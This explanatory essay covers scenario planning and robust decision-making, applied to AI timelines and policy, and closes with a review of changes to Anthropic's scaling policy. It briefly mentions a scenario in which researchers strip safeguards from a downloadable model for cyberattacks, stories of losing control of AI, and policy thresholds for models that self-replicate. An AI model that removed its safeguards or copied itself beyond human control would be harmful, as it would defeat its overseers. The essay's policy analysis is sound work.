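Herman Kahn, who later co-wrote *The Year 2000*, developed scenario planning at RAND in the 1950s to study how a nuclear war might start and spread. No two nuclear powers had fought such a war, so he had no past cases to work from. He wrote out possible wars step by step so that officials could see which decisions would change the outcome.

The oil company Shell made scenarios famous in business. According to a 1985 article by Pierre Wack, who led the work there, Shell's managers in the early 1970s expected demand for oil to keep growing much as before. In 1972 his team showed them what continued growth would require. Companies would have to find and develop vast new oilfields, producing countries would have to keep pumping oil faster than they needed the money, and no war or accident could interrupt supplies, because there was almost no spare capacity.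 Wack called these three conditions miracles. War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers cut supplies, and by January 1974 the oil price had roughly quadrupled.

Nobody seriously disputes that Shell's planners described a price shock before it came, but it is much less clear how much this helped the company. In the popular story, scenarios turned Shell from one of the weakest of the seven big oil companies into one of the strongest. That story comes largely from Wack and Peter Schwartz, his successor at Shell, who both had reason to think well of the method. But Wack also wrote that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres were acting on the scenarios, so he redesigned the scenarios.

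Shell's good decade is weak evidence for scenario planning, because Shell is only one company and its success has other possible explanations. Relative to its sales, it owned less Middle Eastern oil than some of its rivals, so it had less to lose when governments there took over the fields. Expecting expensive oil also didn't guarantee good investments. At about the time of the crisis, Shell bought into an American nuclear reactor business and lost heavily on it.

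### Building and using a set of scenarios

Suppose a tax authority must decide by the end of 2027 what to do about its telephone helpline. It could sign a 15-year lease on a building for 1,000 staff, give one AI supplier a ten-year contract to answer most enquiries, or extend its current lease for three years while it tests AI on simple questions.

The planners begin with this decision because it determines which parts of the future they need to think about. They list the forces that could affect the helpline, such as wages, the number of pensioners, the law on automated advice, taxpayers' trust in AI and what AI can do. Then they separate the forces they can forecast from those they can't. The number of pensioners in 2032 matters a lot, but the authority can forecast it well, so it is the same in every scenario.

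The planners choose the two uncertainties that matter most, how fast AI improves and how fast it is adopted, and define them precisely enough to check. Improvement counts as fast if, by 2032, AI can settle a disputed tax case as reliably as a trained officer. Adoption counts as fast if AI handles more than half of all enquiries by then. Each can be fast or slow, which gives four scenarios, and the planners test each option in all four.

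| Scenario | The helpline in 2032 | 15-year lease | Ten-year AI contract | Three-year extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy phones (slow capability, slow adoption) | People still answer most calls | Works well | The authority pays for a service few people use | Works, but the rent may rise |
| Confident mistakes (slow capability, fast adoption) | AI answers most questions, gets many hard ones wrong, and people call to correct them | Provides staff to fix the errors | Ties the authority to the source of the errors | The trial reveals the errors early |
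| Waiting for permission (fast capability, slow adoption) | AI could do the work, but the law requires a human decision | Works until the law changes | Pays off only if the law changes | Lets the authority wait for the law |
| Machines calling machines (fast capability, fast adoption) | Taxpayers' AI agents send far more questions and appeals than people ever did | The building is nearly empty | Suits the work, but the agreed price assumed fewer enquiries | Leaves little time to build a new service |

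Working through the consequences of fast adoption in the last scenario shows that machines could flood the authority with enquiries, which is worth knowing even if nobody can say how likely it is. A planner who had forecast only AI's capabilities might have expected the helpline to receive few enquiries.

Finally, the planners choose signs that would show which scenario is becoming more likely. The authority could test new AI systems every three months on old disputes whose correct outcomes it knows, and record how many callers choose AI when they could speak to a person instead. If the test scores rise quickly but few callers choose AI, "Waiting for permission" is becoming more likely.

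The choice of uncertainties determines which futures planners consider. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines advances in AI with trends in talent. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats capability and adoption as separate uncertainties, as the tax authority does. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, left the speed of adoption out of the core factors behind its scenarios because it expects the number of users to depend largely on how capable and safe AI is and how developers compete. This is a reasonable way to limit the number of scenarios, but the tax authority might never have written "Waiting for permission" if it had made the same assumption. An organisation that buys technology should probably treat capability and adoption separately, given how long factories took to benefit from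 electricity.

### What experiments have found

Experiments support some of the benefits advocates claim, but they measure people's judgments, not the results of their decisions. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which management students gave ranges for uncertain quantities before and after working with scenarios. The ranges generally became wider, but they could become narrower if the scenarios were too extreme, perhaps because the students didn't find such scenarios believable.

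Wider ranges are an improvement for most people because their ranges are usually too narrow. Suppose a planner is 90% sure that each range contains the true value, but only half the ranges do. If the planner's errors follow a bell curve, making every range 50% wider would raise that share to about 69%. To reach 90%, the ranges would need to be about 2.4 times their original width. A scenario exercise that widens a planner's ranges can therefore help even if the planner remains badly overconfident.

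Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) tested whether scenario planning reduces framing bias, in which the wording of a choice changes people's decisions. In the classic 1981 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked participants to choose between a safe programme and a gamble. When told that the safe programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When told that 400 people would die under it, only 22% did, although the outcome was the same. Meissner and Wulf found that scenario planning reduced framing bias and led to higher ratings for decision quality than conventional planning tools did. But nobody carried out the decisions, so the ratings don't show whether the decisions would have worked.

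Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied how working experts judged long-range investments in freight transport. After considering a scenario, the experts tended to favour an investment more if it would be useful in that scenario and less if it wouldn't. After using several scenarios, they moved towards more flexible investments.

Imagining a single scenario shouldn't change anyone's judgment much unless it reveals something they had overlooked. The finding is therefore a reason to avoid showing planners only one. The move towards flexibility is more encouraging, but flexibility costs money, and the study couldn't show whether the experts would have paid too much for it.

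### How a good story distorts the odds

Thinking through several futures can also make all of them seem too likely. In experiments for *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked people how likely different futures for Canada were, including Quebec's secession, and had them work through detailed scenarios for each. Afterwards, their probabilities for outcomes that couldn't happen together added up to well over one. The effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers who usually forecast best, because they could imagine how almost any outcome might come about.

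Planners might similarly give the tax authority's four scenarios probabilities of 35%, 30%, 30% and 25%, which add up to 120%. Dividing each number by 1.2 would bring the total to 100%, but it wouldn't correct the individual estimates if vividness had inflated some more than others.

Details make this worse. In a study Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983, some professional forecasters at a conference estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations the next year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would break down. Typical answers were 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The two events together can't be more likely than the break, because every future with both events includes the break. The invasion made the story easier to believe by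 supplying a reason for the break, even though it added another event that had to happen.

Suppose an AI scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17

A reader who finds every step believable may well conclude that the story will probably come true, when it has a 17% chance. But the ending can be more likely than the story, because other events could also lead to it. If one step in a story about losing control of AI is unlikely, the whole story is unlikely, but people could still lose control in some other way.

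*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, warns about these effects in security policy. It defines "futurethink" as the use of fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies. Planners are more likely to anchor on a scenario if they have only one, but officials who receive several often fix on a favourite. Government agencies can make this worse by asking writers to explore a particular threat and then treating the result as a sign that the threat is likely. Frightening scenarios are especially risky because fear can lead people to ignore probability altogether.

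Preparing for one scenario can also make another more likely. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged governments to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which increased the risk of accidental war. A government that plans only for a rival suddenly taking the lead in AI could make a similar mistake by rushing its own systems into use.

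The Brookings paper recommends a varied set of scenarios that includes ordinary dangers as well as exotic ones. It praises Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which exposed both conflicts between state and federal authorities and hospitals' inability to handle a surge of patients. Those weaknesses were worth fixing however unlikely the attack was.

Its advice on realism is harder to apply to AI. Montgomery and Nelson want scenarios to change as little as possible about the expected path of technology, and they object to scenarios that depend on machine-learning methods that don't yet exist. This would rule out many fanciful scenarios. But forecasters who stayed close to familiar trends in 2022 badly underestimated AI, so planners who applied the rule strictly would probably have left out what happened. Planners could follow the rule in most of their scenarios and deliberately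 break it in one.

### What current AI scenarios offer

Most recent sets of AI scenarios are exploratory, meaning that they start from the present and describe what could happen. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. According to the summary in the Centre's *The future of AI*, the scenarios differ mainly in whether AI quickly automates AI research and whether one developer dominates.

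The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considers only how far AI's capabilities will advance. Its paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four possibilities for 2030. If progress stalls, AI can do tasks that take people hours, but needs a lot of help. If it slows, AI can do clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

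RAND published eight scenarios in 2025 about how AGI could change the balance of power between countries. A RAND newsletter, reposted by geopolitic.ro (2025), describes three of them. In "The New '90s", centralised AGI development strengthens the United States, while in "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens rivals such as China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction.

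| Set | Contents | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Five scenarios with ten endings | Speed of progress and concentration of development |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Four scenarios with eight variants | AI capability by 2030 |
| RAND | Eight scenarios | Mainly centralised or decentralised AGI development |
| Government Office for Science | Five scenarios | Capability, access, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation |

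A ministry planning for unemployment would learn little from the OECD's scenarios alone, because it would have to work out for itself how employers would use each level of AI. The British scenarios cover employers' use of AI and job losses. They leave out any new action by the British government, so that departments can add a policy and ask what it would change.

This is harder with the think tank's stories, which already include governments' reactions. In one ending of its "Plateau" scenario, researchers break the safeguards on a powerful AI model that anyone can download. Criminals use the altered versions for a wave of cyberattacks, and governments then ban publishing large models. Readers can't tell from the story whether an earlier ban would have prevented the attacks or done more harm than good. But the story gives them a reason to question the assumption that slow progress would keep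 AI safe, because the attacks happen in the scenario where AI advances least.

Scenario writers' choices strongly affect which futures readers see. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine, each of which either happens or doesn't, giving 512 possible combinations. The team removed 128 of these, a quarter of the total, by ruling out just one pairing, an escalating AI rivalry between America and China without automated AI research. It thought governments wouldn't see AI as urgent enough in that case, but governments have raced for technologies with much smaller expected benefits.

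The team also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. It didn't consider those futures unlikely. This choice makes sense for finding weaknesses in a policy, but counting the scenarios would give a misleading estimate of how dangerous such models are.

The Government Office for Science used a similar method for its original set of scenarios. It started with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. The team reduced these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. A vote can exclude a strange scenario that only one expert takes seriously, even though it may be the one nobody has prepared for.

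These sets are also less independent than their number suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* commented on the think tank's drafts, as did Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who wrote much of the OECD paper. The think tank also took some of its upper limits for computing power from *AI 2027*. Several sets may therefore describe the same danger because they share a source.

Scenarios about AI also go out of date quickly. The British government built its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. In the think tank's "Plateau" scenario, published in July 2025, progress levels off during 2026. But the best score on FrontierMath more than doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026. Progress could still level off later, so planners should keep the scenario but change its dates. They should also consider it less likely than they did in 2025.

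Having to act in a scenario is more demanding than reading one, and it can reveal practical problems that readers miss, such as two departments that each expect the other to respond. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants advise the American government during a crisis, in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that each crisis is also a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI.

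### Scenarios that start from a wanted outcome

A normative scenario starts with a future its authors want and describes how people could get there. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed example for AI. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and push superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040.

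*Plan A* recommends a plan and predicts what would follow if governments carried it out, but it doesn't expect them to do so. Evidence that an international agreement is unlikely therefore doesn't contradict *Plan A*, but evidence that countries could easily cheat on such an agreement would. Kokotajlo and colleagues, by contrast, wrote *AI 2027* to be as accurate a prediction as possible.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the plan "a wish list", and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says it reads "a bit like a fairy tale" because world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. That criticism has some merit even though the plan isn't a prediction, because the AI Futures Project says in its launch post that the plan is plausible enough to aim for. A government that pursues an agreement it can't get may also have less time for other measures.

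*Plan A* defends its format by arguing that most AI policies look worse once someone tries to write a detailed, believable story in which they succeed. Writing such a story is a useful test for any plan because the writer has to say who agrees to what, when, and how they deal with cheating. But a writer who knows the story must end well may be too generous about each step. *Plan A* partly guards against this by comparing its plan with four others and discussing secret AI projects in a supplement.

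Whether the plan would work may also depend on when an automated coder arrives, and Lifland and colleagues each gave a separate range for that date. Brendan Halstead, who also worked on *Plan A*, gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by January 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after January 2050. An agreement in 2029 could come too late if the coder arrives early, and could be hard to maintain for decades if it arrives late. The story had to use one timeline, but a government that adopted the plan would need versions for others.

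### Do scenarios need probabilities?

The British, OECD and think-tank scenario sets all leave out probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations considered including them but preferred readers to think about each future and the choices that lead to it. Officials may stop preparing for a scenario once it is labelled 10% likely. Sarma and colleagues compare AI scenarios with military plans for a war over Taiwan, which governments prepare without first agreeing on how likely the war is. They recommend choosing plausible scenarios that would matter a great deal and that planners are unprepared for.

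Someone who has to divide a budget between scenarios has to judge how likely each one is. If a report gives no probabilities, readers will supply their own, perhaps by treating all the scenarios as equally likely or assuming that the middle one is the forecast. Some organisations also make forecasts without numbers. The Centre for Future Generations calls AI futures without disruption "unlikely", and the Government Office for Science expects AI's capabilities to keep increasing. Neither gives a probability, so nobody can score these claims.

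A scenario's probability also needs a clear meaning. If researchers ask people which of three scenarios the future will most resemble, the answers will add up to 100% even if none of the scenarios comes true. A 30% answer means a 30% chance that the scenario will be the closest match, which is a much weaker claim than a 30% chance that it will happen as described.

The tax authority can avoid this problem because its four scenarios cover every combination of fast and slow capability gain and adoption. Suppose its planners give fast capability gain a 60% chance, and fast adoption a 50% chance if capability gain is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. The scenarios then get 30% for "Machines calling machines", 30% for "Waiting for permission", 8% for "Confident mistakes" and 32% for "Busy phones". These must total 100%, so the planners can't inflate all four the way Tetlock's participants inflated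 theirs. Treating the scenarios as equally likely would have given "Confident mistakes" 25%, about three times the probability the planners' own beliefs imply.

These probabilities apply to the broad combinations, not to the stories. Even if AI improves and spreads quickly, machines might never flood the helpline with appeals.

Planners can look for weaknesses without assigning probabilities, but they need at least rough ones when the remedies cost money. Suppose the authority could spend £2 million on a team that would save it £40 million in the "Confident mistakes" scenario and nothing otherwise. The team is worth paying for if the scenario has more than a 5% chance of happening. The planners therefore need to decide only whether the chance is above 5%, not whether it is 8% or 20%.

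## How can a plan avoid committing to one predicted future?

A government or company can study several scenarios and still end up prepared for only one, because its early spending has made the other options too expensive. This lock-in, where an earlier choice becomes too costly to reverse, can happen without anyone deciding to rely on a single forecast.

### How a forecast becomes lock-in

Money that a company has spent and can't get back is a sunk cost. It shouldn't affect the company's next decision, but it often does. In a 1985 experiment by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, people imagined running an aircraft company and had to decide whether to spend $1 million on a plane that radar couldn't detect, although a competitor had just started selling a better one. Of those who read that the company had already spent $9 million on the plane, 85% said they would spend the money, compared with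 17% of those who read nothing about earlier spending.

Sunk costs can also lock a company into a disappointing project even when it reasons correctly. In 2026 the largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, largely because they expect demand for AI to keep growing quickly. Suppose one of them has spent $6 billion on a data centre and needs another $4 billion to finish it. If demand disappoints and the finished centre will earn only $5 billion, the company should still finish it, because it would lose $5 billion overall by finishing and $6 billion by stopping. With a better forecast, it would never have started the project. If the centre will earn only $3 billion, the company should stop, and carrying on because of the $6 billion already spent would repeat the mistake in the experiment.

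Once the centre is finished, its owner will keep it running as long as revenue covers electricity and staff, even if it never repays the cost of construction. But AI chips go out of date within a few years, so the owner regularly has to decide whether to buy more. The building and its power connection last much longer and could serve other kinds of computing. Sarma and colleagues treat heavy investment as a robust sign that the industry expects progress soon, though they warn that markets can form bubbles.

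A technology can become hard to leave because other people use it. The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how chance events can decide which of two technologies wins when each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose companies choose one at a time between two kinds of AI chip, A and B. Half prefer A by 5 points and half prefer B by 5. Each company that chooses a chip also makes it worth 1 point more to later companies, because programmers write more software for it. At first, each company picks the chip it prefers. If A happens to get 6 customers ahead, even a company that prefers B does better with A, by 6 − 5 = 1 point. Every later company then chooses A, and A's lead keeps growing. If the companies arrive in random order, one chip will eventually get far enough ahead for this to happen, and it may not be the one that would have been better after more development.

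Paul David's 1985 account of the QWERTY keyboard is the usual example of technological lock-in. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. Economists disagree about whether this did any harm. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence that a rival layout was faster was poor, and pointed to a 1956 government test in which retraining typists wasn't worth the cost. People may keep an old standard simply because switching isn't worth the trouble.

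In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described the dilemma that lock-in creates for governments. While a technology is new, they can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

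Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He recommended choosing options that are easy to correct and whose faults show up quickly. Planners have since developed more systematic ways to find such options, mostly for managing water and flooding.

### Testing a plan in many futures

In robust decision making, planners start with a possible plan, search for futures in which it fails, and then improve it. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out this method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It reverses the order planners often follow, which is to agree on a forecast and then look for the best plan. A robust plan does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best plan for any of them.

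Suppose an employment ministry plans to offer 50,000 retraining places a year to people who lose their jobs to AI, and wants nobody to wait more than six months. Its analysts list what the ministry can't control, such as how many people lose their jobs, how many of them want retraining and how long the courses have to be. They then build a computer model that calculates waiting times from these numbers.

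The analysts run the model with 1,000 combinations of the uncertain numbers, and the plan fails in 300 of them because people wait too long. Next they look for what the failures have in common. They might find that 290 of the 1,000 combinations have both heavy job losses and courses longer than a year, and that the plan fails in 270 of those. These two conditions account for 90% of the failures, and the plan fails 93% of the time when both hold. The analysts found this important scenario by searching for the plan's weaknesses, so they didn't have to think of it themselves.

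They can change the plan, perhaps by paying colleges to keep spare places, and run the same 1,000 combinations again. The new plan will probably fail less often but cost more. The ministry doesn't have to judge until this point whether heavy job losses and long courses are likely enough to justify the extra cost. People with very different AI timelines may be able to agree on that judgment.

The 300 failures don't mean the plan has a 30% chance of failing, because the analysts didn't choose the combinations by how likely they were.

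David Groves, Lempert and colleagues used the method with a water agency in southern California. They found that the agency's plan was most likely to fail if the climate became much drier, less rain soaked into the ground, and climate change cut the supply of imported water more than expected. Water planners can base their models on long records of rainfall and rivers. Nobody has comparable data on how AI capabilities affect employment, so the ministry's results would depend much more on its analysts' assumptions.

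### Planning several routes

A plan that can cope with almost anything may be needlessly expensive if planners have time to wait and see. In 2013 the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners work out under what conditions each action would stop being good enough, what could replace it and how long the replacement would take. They draw the results like a metro map, where lines represent actions and stations show where planners can switch from one action to another.

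The best-known plan of this kind is Thames Estuary 2100, which protects London from flooding. Its planners at the Environment Agency expected the sea to rise by roughly 90 centimetres by 2100, but wanted to be prepared for as much as 2.7 metres. Building for 2.7 metres immediately would probably have wasted a lot of money, while building only for 90 centimetres could have left the city exposed.

They therefore worked out how much sea-level rise each option could handle. Improving the existing walls and the Thames Barrier would be enough for a moderate rise, while a larger one might require a new barrier. They could put the options in order without knowing when the sea would reach a particular height. They then estimated how long each option would take to plan and build, and counted backwards to find the latest time to decide. In the meantime, the agency could maintain the existing defences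 and protect land that it might need later.

The British government approved the plan in 2012. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan regularly. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the defences upriver of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It has until about 2040 to decide how to replace or improve the barrier for the long term, and the new or improved barrier should be ready by 2070.

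The Thames is an easier case than AI because the sea rises slowly and tide gauges measure it accurately. People also broadly agree on what counts as a flood, but not on what counts as AGI.

### How early does a trigger have to come?

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. If the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year and a new barrier takes 30 years to build, work has to start while the water is still 30 centimetres below the dangerous level. The margin has to be much larger for something that grows exponentially.

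Suppose a government wants a law in force before AI reaches a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and the law takes two years to pass. If time horizons double every four months, they will double six times while the government prepares the law. It therefore has to start when the time horizon is only 2,000/2⁶, or about 31 hours. The general rule is

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

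| Doubling time | Trigger if the law takes two years | Trigger if the law takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | about 170 hours | about 1,300 hours |
| Four months | about 31 hours | about 1,000 hours |
| 89 days | about 7 hours | about 770 hours |

If time horizons double every 89 days, the government is already late, because the best models have passed the seven-hour trigger. Even a trigger of 31 hours would be hard to use, since METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The government would do better to shorten its preparation. If it drafts the law in advance and needs only four months to pass it, the trigger can be at least 770 hours at any of these growth rates, and the choice of growth rate matters much less.

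### Comparing plans by regret

Planners can also compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan for the same future. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. This rule doesn't require estimates of how likely each future is.

Suppose a government can commit early by rebuilding its institutions for AGI now, commit late by assuming that AGI is decades away, or follow a staged plan. Under the staged plan, it builds a small testing agency and drafts emergency laws now, then expands them when certain triggers occur. The losses in the table are invented and include the cost of preparing and the harm from being unprepared. Regrets are in brackets.

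| Plan | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives in the middle | AGI arrives late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit early | 2 (0) | 5 (2) | 9 (8) | 8 |
| Commit late | 12 (10) | 5 (2) | 1 (0) | 10 |
| Staged plan | 4 (2) | 3 (0) | 3 (2) | 2 |

If AGI arrives late, for example, the best plan loses 1 and committing early loses 9, so the regret from committing early is 8. The staged plan has the smallest maximum regret. It is never more than 2 worse than the best plan, although it isn't the best if AGI arrives early or late.

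Someone who has a timeline can compare expected losses instead. Let E, M and L be the probabilities of early, middle and late arrival. Committing early has a lower expected loss than the staged plan if

2E + 5M + 9L < 4E + 3M + 3L

which simplifies to

E > M + 3L

Committing early costs 6 more than the staged plan if AGI arrives late, but only 2 more if it arrives in the middle, so the probability of late arrival counts three times as much as the probability of middle arrival. Since the three probabilities add up to 100%, the condition means that E must be greater than 50% plus L. Someone who gives late arrival a 10% chance should therefore commit early only if they give early arrival more than a 60% chance.

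Few forecasters are that confident. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance of transformative AI arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. If "early" means the first two of these terms, E is 63% and L is 24%. Committing early would require E to be above 74%, so the staged plan is better even for a forecaster known for early dates.

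This result depends heavily on the invented losses. If committing early lost 5 instead of 9 when AGI arrived late, the condition would be E > M + L, and anyone who gave early arrival more than a 50% chance should commit early. Kokotajlo's 63% would then be enough. A government may therefore need to study what it would lose by preparing too soon as carefully as it studies timelines.

The regret rule can also lead to a bad choice when planners know something about the probabilities. If late arrival has a 90% chance and the other two have 5% each, committing late has an expected loss of 1.75, compared with 3.05 for the staged plan. The regret rule would still favour the staged plan because it ignores how unlikely early arrival is.

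The staged plan is good only if its triggers come in time. If they come too late and the plan loses 10 instead of 4 when AGI arrives early, its maximum regret rises from 2 to 8, the same as for committing early. Committing early then has the lower expected loss whenever 4E > M + 3L. With Kokotajlo's probabilities, committing early would lose about 4.1 on average and the staged plan about 7.4.

### RAND's advice on AGI

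Sarma and colleagues apply similar ideas to AGI in a 2026 report for RAND, which language models mostly drafted and people reviewed. They advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than build a plan around one date. They also recommend sorting policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Skilled staff, the ability to test AI systems and ways to coordinate with other countries are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety rules in the near future make sense mainly if it will arrive soon, while waiting to see how jobs change makes sense mainly if it won't.

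They also recommend different evidence for different kinds of policy.

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When an AI system shows a dangerous capability, even before release | A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
| Research, skills and computing infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the timeline | These take years to build, and stopping and restarting is expensive |
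| Jobs and wages | When AI measurably affects employment, pay or productivity | Governments can observe these effects and adjust their response |

Governments can wait for job losses before they increase unemployment benefits, but they need to set up the payment system beforehand, which Sarma and colleagues say can take years of legislation and administration. They add that if AI quickly replaced a broad range of office work, retraining might not help, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

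The advice on research depends on timelines more than Sarma and colleagues suggest. More money for AI research and computing could make AGI arrive sooner, so a government that thinks AGI is both close and dangerous might reasonably want to spend less on them, or to spend only on safety. Sarma and colleagues also largely assume that the United States should keep its lead in AI, and someone who doesn't share that aim would sort the policies differently.

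They consider both sides of the argument over preparing too soon. If AGI arrives and governments aren't ready, everyone will see the harm. The harm from premature rules is harder to see, because nobody can count the research that never happened or the small companies that never started. But they also warn that people could use the risk of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending on safety. The two sides disagree about the 9 in the regret table, and neither has a good estimate of it.

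Sarma and colleagues want governments to name their triggers in advance, such as AI doing more than half of AI research. However, they warn against treating such triggers as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. Experts argued about what each one meant, and the right response depended on circumstances nobody had foreseen. A trigger should therefore lead governments to reassess the plan.

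A review avoids automatic overreactions, but it takes time. If time horizons double every four months, they will almost triple during a six-month review, before anyone acts. A review also gives officials a chance to explain away a result they don't like. It would work better with a deadline and a default action that takes effect if they can't agree.

### Waiting and hedging also have costs

Waiting for more certainty is worthwhile only if planners will learn something useful before they have to choose. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the uncertainty about AI probably won't end until transformative AI is almost here, when governments will have only their crudest options left. He compares planners who wait because they are uncertain to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

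Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He calls such wide distributions "broad timelines" and thinks most people should have them, because so many well-informed experts disagree.

Preparing for several dates costs more than preparing for the right one. Suppose a company can build a data centre with four halls for $4 billion, or build one hall at a time for $1.2 billion each. If it needs all four, building them separately costs an extra $0.8 billion, but if it needs only one, it saves $2.8 billion. Building one at a time is cheaper on average unless the company thinks the chance of needing all four is above about 78%. This calculation leaves out customers the company might lose while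 it builds the later halls, which could make waiting much more expensive.

Some steps can't be divided like this. Once a company publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. It can limit the model to a few trusted users first, but publishing it is still all or nothing. Other projects take too long to postpone until a trigger occurs. Ord's examples are founding a research field and rising through a government department.

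Ord argues that long projects are often worth starting even if transformative AI might arrive before they finish. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that there is a 20% chance of transformative AI arriving by then. If the book would be useless in that case, the risk reduces its expected value by only 20%. In a 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says that even a 50% loss can be acceptable if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives. Long projects should also depend less on who currently runs governments and AI companies, because many of those people may no longer be in charge by 2035.

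One commenter on Ord's essay accepts that timelines should be broad but still thinks most people should focus on short ones. The commenter gives full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, and argues that early arrival would be more dangerous and easier to plan for in detail, since less will have changed. The commenter also thinks work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later, while the reverse is less often true. This is plausible for tests of dangerous capabilities, but less so for a treaty or a new research field, which might take ten years to become useful.

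Ord suggests that different people should prepare for different dates. A government can avoid relying on one predicted future even if each department specialises in one period, as long as someone is responsible for each plausible period. This takes fewer resources than having every department prepare for all of them, but somebody has to check that the departments haven't all chosen the same date.

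Ord also considers it a common mistake about timelines to choose a plan that minimises regret. He means the feeling of having wasted years on a project that AI made pointless, which can put people off good long-term work. Regret in Savage's sense is a calculated difference between two losses rather than a feeling.

### Will anyone act when the trigger comes?

Anthropic's safety policy, first published in September 2023, is the clearest test so far of a plan based on triggers. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause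 training of more powerful models" in that case.

The triggers had an effect. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says it developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because of the policy. It introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025, although it wasn't certain its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

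But Anthropic also relaxed parts of the policy as its models improved. In October 2024 it decided that a model able to copy itself and adapt without human help would lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the month it introduced the stricter safeguards, it widened the group of insiders that its security measures didn't have to stop. According to its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic judged on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

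Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits it to delaying development in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. First, Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have such a model, has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, it will delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own measures aren't as good.

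Anthropic does not commit to delaying if a close competitor has weak safeguards. This may well be the usual situation, because the leading American companies are close together. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but outsiders can't plan around that freedom as they could around a promise.

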